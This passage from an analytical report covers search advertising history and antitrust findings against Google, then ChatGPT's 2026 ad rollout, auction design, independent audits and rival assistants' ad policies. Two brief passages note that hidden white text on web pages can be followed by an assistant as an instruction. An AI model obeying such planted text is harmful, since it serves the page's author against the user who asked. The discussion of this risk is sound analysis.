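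*Analyzing advertising labels* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2018), a study run for the FTC in 2014 and 2015, found that simple design changes helped people recognize ads. But soon after the FTC had asked for stronger shading, Google replaced its shaded background with a small yellow "Ad" tag next to each ad. In 2020 it changed the tag to plain black text, in the spot where ordinary results carried the website's icon. In October 2025, twelve years after the second FTC letter, Google began grouping its text ads under a "Sponsored results" heading that stays in view as the user scrolls, with a button to hide the ads.

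### What search ads are worth to users and advertisers

Poor labels would matter less if the ads were useful, and there is good evidence that some are. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment in which a US search engine varied the prominence of ads for 3.3 million users. Users who saw less prominent ads used the engine less than those who saw the usual page, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ads were only a nuisance. The engine also earned less ad revenue from them.

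Search counts and short-term revenue can both mislead a company about the quality of its results, because people who cannot find what they want search again and click on ads. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users of Microsoft's Bing very poor results. Those users each made over 10% more queries, and revenue per user rose by over 30%.

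Sahni and Zhang answer this fairly well. People shown more prominent ads also came back for more separate sessions, which frustrated users should not do. The difference persisted after the experiment ended, and it was larger among people who also used a competing engine and could easily have left. They attribute this to ads filling gaps in the organic results. Newer websites advertise more, presumably because a ranking algorithm has little information about them. The newest tenth of websites lost 10% of their traffic when the engine made ads less prominent.

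The result applies to a modest change on one engine. It does not show that users would like twice as many ads, or ads they could not tell from results. Data from one online booking marketplace suggest that the top of the page is the wrong place for ads. A model fitted to its users' behaviour implies that organic listings in the top positions would get 34% more clicks on laptops than sponsored ones do, and that those clicks would lead to bookings 44% more often. In the same model, sponsored listings do best in the middle of the page and below.

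Users respond to bad search ads mostly by learning to ignore them, which they can do only when they recognize them as ads. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) measured this at Google. People who saw many ads, or poor ones, gradually learned to click on fewer of them. Google's researchers estimated that this effect was strong enough that the company would gain in the long run by showing fewer ads, and Google cut the number on its mobile results pages by half.

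Advertisers can also get less for their money than they think. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, by Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, describes a series of experiments at eBay, which was buying ads on searches that contained the word "eBay". In 2012 eBay stopped buying these ads on Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google's. According to the paper's supplement (2015), clicks from Microsoft's engine to eBay were 5.6% lower afterwards. Traffic from Google fell too, so most of this drop was seasonal. After correcting for that, eBay lost only about 0.5% of its clicks, because nearly everyone who would have clicked on the ad clicked on the free link below it instead.

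The airline in Brin and Page's example also paid for an ad on searches for its own name, but the search engine did not show a free link to its site. eBay paid even though its free link did appear, because until it turned the ads off it could not tell how many of the visitors who clicked them would have come without them.

Blake and colleagues then tested ads on ordinary product searches, such as those for shoes or guitars. They turned the ads off for about two months in roughly 30% of US regions and compared sales with those elsewhere. The estimated return was −63%, or $37 back for every $100 spent on ads. This estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from losing more than the full amount spent to nearly breaking even. A conventional analysis of the same spending, which credits the ads with the purchases of everyone who clicks, gave a return of well over 1,000%. The ads did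 win over new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway.

eBay was already famous, and a company that nobody has heard of would probably do better. That fits Sahni and Zhang's finding that ads help newer websites most. In both studies, ads are worth most where they tell people something new. An engine charges for the click either way.

### What the court found about Google

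The case for relying on reputation to restrain a search engine assumes that users will leave if results get worse. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with general search results. Google handled about 89% of US general searches in 2020, and nearly 95% of those on phones. It paid Apple, Samsung and others for default placement, including $26.3 billion in 2021.

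The court found that Google could raise the price of text ads without meaningful constraint from competitors. Google did this by adjusting its auction in steps small enough for advertisers to mistake for normal fluctuations. Mehta rejected part of the government's case, finding that Google had no monopoly in the broader search advertising market, where Amazon and other companies compete.

The court's finding on quality is more relevant to honest results. In 2020 Google studied the effect of making its search engine worse and concluded that it would not lose search revenue even if quality fell significantly. Mehta treated this as evidence of monopoly power, since a company with real competitors would expect to lose customers. In terms of the bending condition, λ (the share of users who leave after noticing) was close to zero.

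Still, in the same opinion, the court called Google the best search engine and credited it with continuing to improve. Fear of losing revenue in the near term was apparently not what kept Google's quality up. The study did not, however, test bias towards advertisers, which users might resent more than ordinary bad results.

Mehta set out the remedies a year later in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement as long as the contracts are not exclusive. The ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's Gemini assistant. Google must share some search data with competitors and disclose material changes to its ad auctions, which should make small, quiet price increases harder. In a separate case about Google's advertising technology, Judge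 Leonie Brinkema also found a violation, and in September 2026 she too declined to order a sale. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges let Google keep the tools it had used illegally. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

Both sides have appealed in the search case, so the findings could still change. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others. In October Google asked the court to throw out the finding, arguing that it had competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports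 that both sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

### How outsiders manipulate results

Outside manipulation of search results is as old as paid listings. In 1998, Brin and Page complained about companies that specialized in manipulating search engines for profit. They noted that engines could not rely on text in a page's code that visitors never see, because site owners abused it. Hiding instructions to an AI system in white text on a white background is a later form of the same practice.

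Their own answer was PageRank, which judges a page by the links that point to it. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T, then

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

Here d is usually 0.85, and the average page scores about 1. A link from an important page raises a page's score more than a link from an obscure one, and a shop cannot raise its score by repeating "best vacuum" a hundred times. But every page starts with 0.15, even if nobody links to it, and pages are easy to make. Suppose the shop sets up 100 worthless pages, each with a single link to its homepage. The homepage's score rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × 0.15 = 12.9, about 13 times the average. If the homepage links back to all 100, it raises their scores, which raises its own further, to about 46.

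Brin and Page had foreseen some of this and suggested giving the starting score only to a chosen group of pages, so that a farm of new pages would be worthless unless one of the chosen pages linked to it. Spammers responded to such defences by buying links from established websites.

The best-known case involved the American retailer J.C. Penney. In the winter of 2010–11 it ranked at or near the top of Google for "dresses", "bedding", "area rugs" and many other searches, and it ranked above Samsonite for "Samsonite carry on luggage". *The New York Times* (2011), in *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, found thousands of links to Penney's website on pages that had nothing to do with its goods. Penney denied knowing about the links and fired its search consultants. After the newspaper contacted Google, Penney's average position for 59 search terms fell from 1.3 to 52 in about ten days.

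Google could punish Penney almost at once, but it did not notice months of manipulation on some of the most valuable searches until a reporter told it. Penney also bought ads from Google, so some people suspected that Google had deliberately ignored the manipulation. Google denied this, and nobody showed otherwise. A provider that earns money from a manipulator will face the same suspicion whenever it fails to catch the manipulation.

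Google then made broader changes to its ranking. Its Panda update in 2011 demoted sites that mass-produced thin articles, and its Penguin update in 2012 demoted sites that bought or exchanged links. Spammers moved on to product reviews, where high-ranking pages earn commissions through affiliate links. A typical page is titled "The 10 best vacuum cleaners" and written by someone who has never used any of them.

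In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) measured how well search engines coped with such pages. They ran 7,392 product-review searches on Google (through Startpage), Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year from late 2022. Most of the product reviews the engines returned contained affiliate links, although only a small share of product reviews on the web did. Higher-ranked pages were, on average, more optimized, had more affiliate links and showed more signs of poor writing. Google's updates removed some of the spam, but usually only briefly, until spammers adapted.

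The paper's title got more attention than its findings. Google's results for these searches had improved somewhat by the end of the year, and Bevendorff and colleagues did not test other kinds of search. An affiliate link does not make a review dishonest, since careful reviewers need an income too. The stronger finding is that commercial pages rise to the top even when no individual page breaks a rule, because a site that earns commissions from its readers can spend more on ranking than someone who reviews vacuums as a hobby.

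In March 2024 Google banned mass-producing pages to gain rankings, whether people or AI write them, and buying expired domains to exploit their old reputation. It later estimated that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. It also acted against established websites that rent out their reputation, such as a newspaper that hosts a coupon section run by another company. Publishers objected that Google was cutting off income they depend on, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the policy is fair to them. The dispute shows how hard it is for a company that sells advertising to police other people's commercial content, because even if the policy protects users, it also reduces the revenue of businesses that compete with Google for advertisers.

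### What carries over to assistants

The history of search suggests that users probably won't detect steering on their own. Most people missed paid results even when search engines labelled them and put them in a fixed place. In the FTC's 2013 letter, which already mentioned voice assistants, staff wrote that paid results should be clearly distinguishable whatever form search takes, as TechRadar's *FTC to search engines* reported. That principle is much harder to apply to a favourable adjective in an assistant's answer than to an ad in a box beside it.

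Much of the reassuring evidence depends on users seeing a list of results. eBay lost almost nothing without its ads because its free link was on the same page. The restaurant app's users could compare the ad with the other listings. When an assistant names one vacuum cleaner, the makers of the others have no free link lower down, and the user has nothing to compare it with unless they ask. A mistake also does more harm, because a single recommendation may be the last thing someone reads before buying, whereas someone sent to the wrong website by a results page can leave it.

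Users' habit of ignoring bad ads would carry over to assistants only for ads they can recognize. Google gained from showing fewer ads because people had learned which part of the page to skip. If a provider slants the answer itself, users have no separate part to skip and could only trust the whole assistant less, which is a much less targeted response and probably a slower one.

Sahni and Zhang's finding may carry over well to assistants, at least for ads in a separate space. Assistants rely heavily on third-party coverage, as Chen found, and a new company has little of it. An ad could tell users about a good vacuum that reviewers have not yet reviewed, just as search ads brought traffic to new websites. This supports ads that users can recognize and check, but not paid wording inside the answer.

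Manipulation is also harder to detect in text that an assistant writes for one user. Anyone who searched for "bedding" in early 2011 could see Penney near the top, so a reporter could document it. An assistant's recommendations vary too much for a single check like that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the sponsorship deal that raises vacuum A's share of recommendations from 20% to 35%, an auditor would need about 140 conversations with the deal and 140 without it, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If the deal raised the share only to 22%, the auditor would need about 6,500 of each. Conversations are easy to automate, so these numbers are manageable, but the conversations without the deal are harder to get because only the provider can switch it off.

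An AI assistant can read dozens of reviews in full and could notice that ten of them repeat the manufacturer's description, which few shoppers have the patience to do. But it hides the clues a shopper would use to spot spam, such as an unfamiliar domain name or a page crammed with affiliate links. Hidden text on a page could only raise its position in a search engine, but an assistant may follow that text as an instruction. An assistant that finds pages through a search engine also inherits whatever spam the engine has failed to remove.

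The court's finding on quality is the least certain to apply to AI assistants. Google had close to 90% of its market and paid for the defaults that kept it there, while assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for many of the same users. Someone who distrusts one assistant can put the same question to another in a minute. Default placement and stored memories could make switching harder, and Google's 2020 study suggests that a provider may then lose little by letting quality fall.

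## Ads in ChatGPT

On December 2, 2025, OpenAI issued a "code red" that directed its resources to improving ChatGPT's core functions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees that ads would have to wait, as would AI agents for health and shopping, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. About six weeks later, on January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026).

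At Harvard in 2024, Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI's business and the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". By June 2025, he no longer opposed them. He said on OpenAI's own podcast, however, that changing the model's answers for whoever paid more would destroy users' trust. OpenAI has since promised not to do that.

### From one country to 89

OpenAI first showed ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, to users in the United States. In March it announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by August 11 it had launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to the updates in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that it also added 31 European markets in August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* reports seven more Asian markets in September, for a total of more than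 60 countries, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports another 26 in October, for a total of 89.

The ad revenue figures are annualized rates, which scale up a recent period's revenue to twelve months. The earliest, for the first six weeks, is a reported figure cited in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of sponsored recommendations. The August figure comes from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the latest from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

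| 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Advertisers | Countries | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | About $100 million | – | 1 | – |
| August 31 | $1 billion | Tens of thousands | – | More than 1 billion |
| September 23 | – | – | More than 60 | – |
| October 21 | – | More than 100,000 | 89 | More than 1.2 billion |
| Early December | $3 billion | – | – | – |

The $3 billion figure is the least reliable in the table. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave it at an industry event, whereas OpenAI published the August figure itself. The $3 billion figure also follows the spike on Cyber Monday, November 30, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. Friar put the rate before the holidays at $2 billion, which is probably a better guide to an ordinary month.

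The number of advertisers also needs some care. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts it at 20,000 in late August, so it grew fivefold in under two months. Some of that growth must have come from self-service buying, which OpenAI opened to businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa on August 31. But the October total counts everyone who has run a campaign since February, including any who tried one and left. (The Information also gives 83 countries instead of 89. By its own count there were 63 in September, and 63 plus 26 is 89.)

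Ad revenue of $3 billion a year, spread over 1.2 billion weekly users, is still only $2.50 per user. Users who see ads bring in more, because the average includes subscribers to ad-free plans and people in countries without ads. But ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, costs $96 a year in the US, as much as the ad revenue from about 38 average users. So OpenAI would lose money if it slanted its answers for advertisers and even a small share of paying subscribers left over it. Users of the free plan have no subscription to cancel, so they restrain OpenAI less.

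### Who sees the ads

OpenAI shows ads on the Free and Go plans, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education. When it launched the test, OpenAI limited ads to logged-in adults and excluded accounts if the user said they were under 18 or OpenAI predicted that they were. It also kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

The ads first appeared in a labelled box at the bottom of answers. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) described them as harmless enough and much like the first ads on Google and Facebook. In October OpenAI confirmed that it was testing another format, which shows ads while ChatGPT is still working on its reply (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026). *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) classed these as display ads, the kind long common on websites.

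Users can avoid ads by paying for Plus or Pro. Free users can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI describes this option only for the Free plan, so Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, may not have it. Anyone can dismiss an ad, find out why it appeared, delete the data OpenAI holds for advertising, or turn off personalization, but these controls only change which ads appear.

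OpenAI promises always to offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan, but makes no promise about the price. In the model by Ji and colleagues, ads on the cheaper plans let a provider charge more for the ad-free one, and nothing in OpenAI's principles would prevent that.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In February OpenAI said it selects ads by matching those submitted by advertisers with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. If several advertisers fit, the company said, the most relevant one comes first.

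The system OpenAI described in October is more elaborate. A custom language model, which OpenAI calls an orchestrator, works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, runs an auction and serves the ad, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. Those turns can reveal much more than typing "best vacuum" into a search engine. A person may ask how to get dog hair out of a carpet and mention that they rent a small flat before asking what a decent vacuum costs.

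Advertisers don't see users' conversations. OpenAI gives them only totals, such as views and clicks. A click may still reveal something about the user, because a person who arrives through an ad matched to conversations about dog hair probably owns a dog. OpenAI says it will add guardrails against narrow targeting, which would limit this kind of leak.

Search engines commonly sell ads through a relevance-weighted second-price auction. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, the system multiplies the bid by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose two vacuum makers want the space below an answer:

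| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | $3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

B wins although it bid less. It pays $2.50 for a click, because that is the bid it needs to match A's score of 2.0 (2.0 / 0.8 = 2.50). This is the standard form of such an auction, but OpenAI's launch announcement gives no pricing rule, and ChatGPT may use a different one.

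If relevance stands for the chance of a click, the weighting also suits the seller of the space. B brings in 0.8 × $2.50 = $2.00 each time its ad appears. An auction on bids alone would give the space to A at B's bid of $3, and A's ad would bring in only 0.4 × $3 = $1.20. (Real ads get far fewer clicks than this, but the comparison comes out the same if both chances are a hundred times smaller.)

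Relevance in this sense is a poor measure of what suits the user. A score that predicts clicks will favour a mediocre vacuum with a tempting ad over a good one with a dull ad. A higher bid can also outweigh relevance. If A raised its bid to $7, it would score 2.8 and win with half of B's relevance, paying $6 per click. OpenAI said in February that the most relevant advertiser would come first. If its auction now works in the standard way, that is true only when the bids are fairly close.

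### What answer independence promises

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists answer independence as one of five principles. It says "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and "Answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you." It also says that ads are always separate and clearly labelled. In February, OpenAI listed independent and unbiased answers among the things that "will always remain true".

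An ad must therefore have zero effect on the answer by Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence. ChatGPT should recommend vacuum A equally often whether or not A's maker has an ad below the answer. That promise is clear and testable for individual ads, but it is less clear whether it also covers the advertising business as a whole, including how OpenAI trains its models and designs ChatGPT now that ads bring in money. The sentence about helpfulness would cover those decisions if OpenAI applied it to all of them, but outsiders can't see how the company measures helpfulness.

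OpenAI's principle covers "answers", but it doesn't specify whether those include follow-up questions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 82% of the ChatGPT replies that named products also asked a question to narrow the choice. Because OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, a question such as "Would you like to see cordless models?" can lead to a topic where advertisers pay more.

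OpenAI also wants users to be able to talk to ads. In January it wrote that users might soon ask an ad the questions they need answered before buying, giving the example of a sponsored listing for holiday cottages. Since September it has been testing "business-sponsored agents" with some US advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. These agents can't be independent of their sponsors, and users who move from ChatGPT's answer to an agent's sales talk, in the same window and much the same tone, risk confusing the two.

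The promise also doesn't specify how complete an answer has to be, and a vaguer answer can get more clicks on the ad below it. In October, OpenAI began testing ads that appear while the user waits for an answer. A vague answer doesn't make these ads more effective, because the user hasn't read it yet. A longer wait does, so OpenAI would have one less reason to make ChatGPT faster.

OpenAI has already loosened its advertising rules on sensitive topics. It excluded ads from conversations about health and politics for the test period, but did not call that rule permanent, as it did its commitment to independent answers. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 12 the company was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. OpenAI could accept health ads and still keep ads away from conversations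 about illness. But because ads follow the topic of the conversation, health ads fit most naturally near the conversations that OpenAI said it would keep free of ads.

Even a fixed rule against showing ads in conversations about sensitive topics would be hard to apply. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a language model could reliably recognize those topics among the billions of personal questions it receives. A parent who wants a vacuum because their child has asthma is asking about both shopping and health. If OpenAI's system treats that as a shopping question, the parent may see an ad that uses the child's illness to sell a vacuum.

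Advertisers could push for further changes because they may be getting poor value. A visit from a ChatGPT ad earns shops $0.89, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad, according to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026). A ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give the same return as Google's ads. One advertiser paid $1.72 per click. At that price, a shop with average results would take in about 52 cents for every dollar it spent.

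That is a single account, and sales per visit leave out people who see an ad and buy later. They also don't show how many buyers would have come anyway, which was eBay's problem. But if the gap is real, either the price of a click has to fall or the ads have to sell more. OpenAI could make them sell more by choosing them better, making them more prominent, or putting them closer to the recommendation. All three are compatible with the wording of answer independence.

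### Why OpenAI wants ads, and what critics fear

OpenAI's main argument for ads is access. Running ChatGPT for people who pay nothing is expensive, and OpenAI says ads let it offer them better models with fewer limits. It also argues that ads help small businesses and new brands reach people who would never have found them otherwise. If better answers make ads more valuable, Ji and colleagues' model supports the argument about access. Sahni and Zhang's search experiment supports the argument about new businesses. Neither argument depends on placing ads inside the answer.

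On March 26, after about six weeks of ads, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", few dismissed ads and improving relevance. These results are welcome, but they are weak evidence because OpenAI gave no numbers and did not say what the trust metrics were. People may have dismissed few ads because they liked them, or because they ignored them, as Google's users learned to do over a longer period. The results would also be the same if ChatGPT's answers were slanted and nobody had noticed.

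Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day ads began in ChatGPT. Two days later she warned in *The New York Times* that OpenAI risked repeating Facebook's mistakes, as Edwards reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (2026). She expected the first ads to respect OpenAI's principles, but feared that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override them later. She did not object to advertising as such.

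Other critics make a similar prediction. OpenAI reserves the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models", which Battelle sees as a wide-open loophole. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* argues that the best ads for advertisers are those nobody recognizes as ads, and predicts that OpenAI will move from labelled boxes toward ads of that kind.

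The record so far partly supports these critics. Within eight months of the launch, OpenAI was testing agents that speak for sponsors and a new position for ads, and it had loosened its rules on health and finance. But it had described the original limits as a starting point, and it has not withdrawn its promise of independent answers. None of the changes shows that an advertiser has influenced an answer.

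NYU Stern's criticism is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Users can see an ad's label, but not the training data or later adjustments to the model. They therefore can't check whether OpenAI has made the answer above the ad favor one product, and have to rely on the company's word.

### The first outside audit

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first independent study of these ads, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, on August 5, 2026. They ran a sock puppet audit, which uses simulated users in place of real ones. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers set up 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood demographics. Using 335 prompts, they held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191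 advertisers.

That is fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. Ads were much more common when the simulated user asked what to buy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, citing the audit, report that ads appeared in 10% to 14% of those sessions.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% (an odds ratio of 0.98). If this relationship holds across the whole income range, the odds for an account from a neighbourhood with a median income $50,000 higher would be about 36% as high (0.98⁵⁰).

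The audit can't explain this pattern. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, OpenAI's system may have valued the accounts differently, or the simulated conversations may have differed in a way that affected the results. The pattern is not evidence that OpenAI set out to show more ads to poor people. The gap is probably wider among real users, because wealthier people can more easily pay for a plan without ads. The audit found no statistically significant difference by race, but according to the paper, the sample was too small to rule one out.

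Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the ads, and consumer goods dominated. The ads usually promoted a company rather than a particular product, which makes them less likely to conflict directly with ChatGPT's recommendation. An ad for a department store, for example, can appear below almost any answer about vacuums without contradicting it.

The researchers also found that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, which confirms that OpenAI kept its promise about layout, at least in the period they studied. This doesn't show whether the answers were independent of the advertising. The reported findings cover who received ads and what the ads promoted, and none compares answers with and without advertising. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) likewise presents the study as an analysis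 of who sees ads.

### How to test the answers for bias

Because OpenAI lets Free users opt out of ads, an outside auditor could test whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of them. The auditor could open many Free accounts, switch ads off in a random half and ask the same shopping questions in each, so that the two groups differ only in whether ads can appear. If ChatGPT recommends advertisers' products more often in the accounts with ads, the ads influence the answers. The auditor could also check whether those accounts get vaguer answers or more commercial follow-up questions.

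The auditor has to compare all the accounts that had ads switched on with all those that had them switched off. Comparing only the answers that came with an ad against those that did not would be misleading, because ChatGPT picks ads to match the conversation. Conversations with a vacuum ad will therefore mention vacuums more often even if the ad changes nothing. But comparing all the accounts makes a bias harder to detect. If an ad raises the chance that ChatGPT recommends vacuum A from 20% to 35%, but ads appear in only 12% of conversations, the average chance across all conversations rises by just 1.8 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, the auditor needs about 8,000 conversations in each group, many fewer than Lurie and her colleagues ran.

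A test of the effect of ads has to use conversations in ChatGPT itself, not OpenAI's developer API. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and to the API within a second of each other, and the two sets of displayed sources shared only 12% of their web domains on average. Their study couldn't have tested the effect of ads, because they used ChatGPT without logging in and OpenAI said its ads were for logged-in users.

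Answers may differ between ChatGPT accounts with ads and accounts that opt out for reasons other than the ads. Accounts that opt out are allowed fewer messages, so an auditor should compare only the first few answers of the day. OpenAI might also treat the two kinds of account differently in ways it hasn't announced.

An advertiser could run a cleaner test on its own brand, much as eBay did with its search ads. It would turn its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks while someone kept asking ChatGPT for recommendations. ChatGPT has more than 100,000 advertisers, so a few might try this, but one that found a bias in its favour would have little reason to publish the result.

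Neither experiment would detect a bias that affects every user. If OpenAI trained a model on feedback that happened to favour advertisers, or chose a vaguer style of answer because it earned more, accounts with and without ads would get the same slanted answers. To detect this, an auditor would need OpenAI's internal records, especially the measures it uses to decide which version of ChatGPT to release. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, which may help because it subjects ChatGPT to independent audits and requires OpenAI to give researchers access to data.

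## How Google, Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity and Anthropic chose differently

OpenAI sells ad space next to ChatGPT's answers and promises that the ads don't change them. Its competitors have different policies. Qiu and Mei compared the companies' official policies in May 2026, and the table below adds later changes.

| Assistant | Where paid content appears | Data used to choose ads | Main commitment |
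|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI search | Around and inside the answer | The search, the answer and, if the user connects them, Gmail, Drive and Photos | A "Sponsored" label |
| Google's Gemini app | Nowhere yet | – | – |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation in that session | Ads stay apart from the answer |
| Meta AI | On Meta's other services; no disclosed ads in the chat | Conversations with Meta AI | No disclosed rule on paid ranking |
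| Perplexity | Nowhere since February 2026 | – | Advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | Nowhere | – | No ads, and no influence by advertisers |

None of these companies openly sells advertisers influence over what its assistant writes. Researchers have designed auctions for selling that influence, including some in which advertisers shape the text almost word by word, but Qiu and Mei found no provider that documents using one. In their comparison, only OpenAI and Anthropic state that advertisers do not influence answers. Google and Microsoft describe where ads appear, which is a weaker commitment because an answer can be slanted even if the ad beside it is clearly labelled.

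### Google moves ads into the answer

Google's search engine has AI Overviews, which are summaries on the ordinary results page, and AI Mode, which lets the user ask follow-up questions. According to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, ads can appear above or below a summary in every market that has AI Overviews, and inside the summary in 12 countries. Google keeps ads on subjects such as health, finance and politics out of the summaries.

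An ad can appear inside a summary only if it fits both the search and the summary's text. In Google's example, someone asks why their pool is green and the summary suggests vacuuming out the debris, so Google can show ads for pool vacuums. Those ads would not fit if the summary suggested using a net the owner already has. Google's revenue therefore depends partly on whether its summaries mention things to buy. If Google tested versions of its summaries by revenue, the results would favour those that mention more products.

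Southern (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* that an analysis of AI Mode found ads on nearly a third of commercial search terms. The advertisers were rarely among the sources cited in the answers, so buying an ad did not appear to get a company cited. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies that AI Mode already cites have less need to advertise, which could also explain the small overlap.

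Google has since tested ads that sit much closer to the answer. In May, it announced two formats that include an "independent AI explainer", a product description that its Gemini model writes to accompany the advertiser's copy. In one format, Gemini also tailors the ad to the search. The other lets ads appear inside lists of recommendations, according to The Keyword. Google labels both as sponsored. Even if the explainer is independent of the advertiser, Google produces it and profits if the ad works. An auditor could check how often the explainers mention a drawback that would put off a buyer.

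Google then tested ads that look like the ordinary text of a reply, with a label above them (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*). In October, his *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* described another test, which placed product listings under a line reading "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, who writes about search engines professionally, studied the screenshots but wasn't sure which products were ads.

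*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries in October and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. Observers have seen ads as late as the fourth follow-up, according to *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026). If every reply had a one-in-three chance of carrying an ad, a search with four follow-ups would show 1.7 ads on average, five times as many as a search that ended with the first answer. Google would then earn more from an answer that left the user with another question.

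Google also increasingly needs the money. Its search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*). One reason given for the slowdown was that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why*).

In October, Google added an exception to its privacy policy, which had ruled out personalized ads based on the contents of Gmail, Drive or Photos. The policy now rules them out "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to other Google services with personalized ads (Ghedin, 2026, *Blink and you missed it*). The change matters most to people who use Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini and Search draw on their mail, photos and files. Someone who connects Gmail so that Search can find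 their hotel booking may now get ads based on that booking. Users can disconnect these services, but Google may keep data it has already saved (Sood, 2026, *Google makes a privacy policy exception*).

In *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?*, Shah (2026) calls the original promise one of Google's longest-standing. Journalists noticed the change within a week, because Google publishes every version of its policy. Google keeps no such public record of how AI Mode words its recommendations, so a change there could go unnoticed for much longer.

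The Gemini app, Google's separate assistant, still had no ads in early December 2026. Google said in December 2025, and again in January, that it had no current plans for them. By April, its chief business officer was open to the idea. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, is now hiring an engineering director to build ads into the app, according to *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026). The models would combine clues from several messages to work out when a user might want to buy something. The listing requires paid content to be clearly distinguishable. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the job, Google replaced "Ads" in its title with "Monetization" but did not change the description.

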